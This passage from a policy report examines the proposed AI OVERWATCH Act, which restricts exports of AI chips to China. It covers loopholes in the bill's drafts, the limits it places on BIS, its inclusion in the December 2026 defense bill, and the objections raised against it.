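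Mast's drafts needed fixes even before the bill could become law. The June version expressly excluded central processing units, which the original had not, and removed Venezuela from the list of countries. It also kept a gap in its ban on new chips, which does not count memory bandwidth, even though the bill requires licenses for data-center chips with fast memory, such as the H20. Nvidia could therefore design a new chip with the H20's computing power and much faster memory, and BIS could license it.

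A statute like this would prevent quiet reversals and suspensions, but it would make mistakes harder to fix. Under the June version, BIS could not change the bill's technical limits until 24 months after the strategy reached Congress. BIS could apparently still tighten the controls by adding chips to entry 3A090, which the bill incorporates, but it could not exempt a harmless chip that the bill's own limits covered.

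By December 2026 the AI OVERWATCH Act was part of the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval leaders needed to include it. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported on December 8 that the House could vote that week. According to Chris McGuire, the former official who criticized the H200 licenses, the text would ban Blackwell sales to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access. As of December 9, the bill had not become law.

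Opponents object both to the chip measures and to their inclusion in the defense bill. Todd Tiahrt argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that lawmakers should keep measures harmful to the AI chip industry out of the bill. When senators moved to add the chip measures in July, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. If the bill becomes law, the President will not be able to offer Blackwell sales in trade talks without going back to Congress. But an 18-month ban that began in December 2026 would expire in June 2028, giving companies and governments a date to prepare for.
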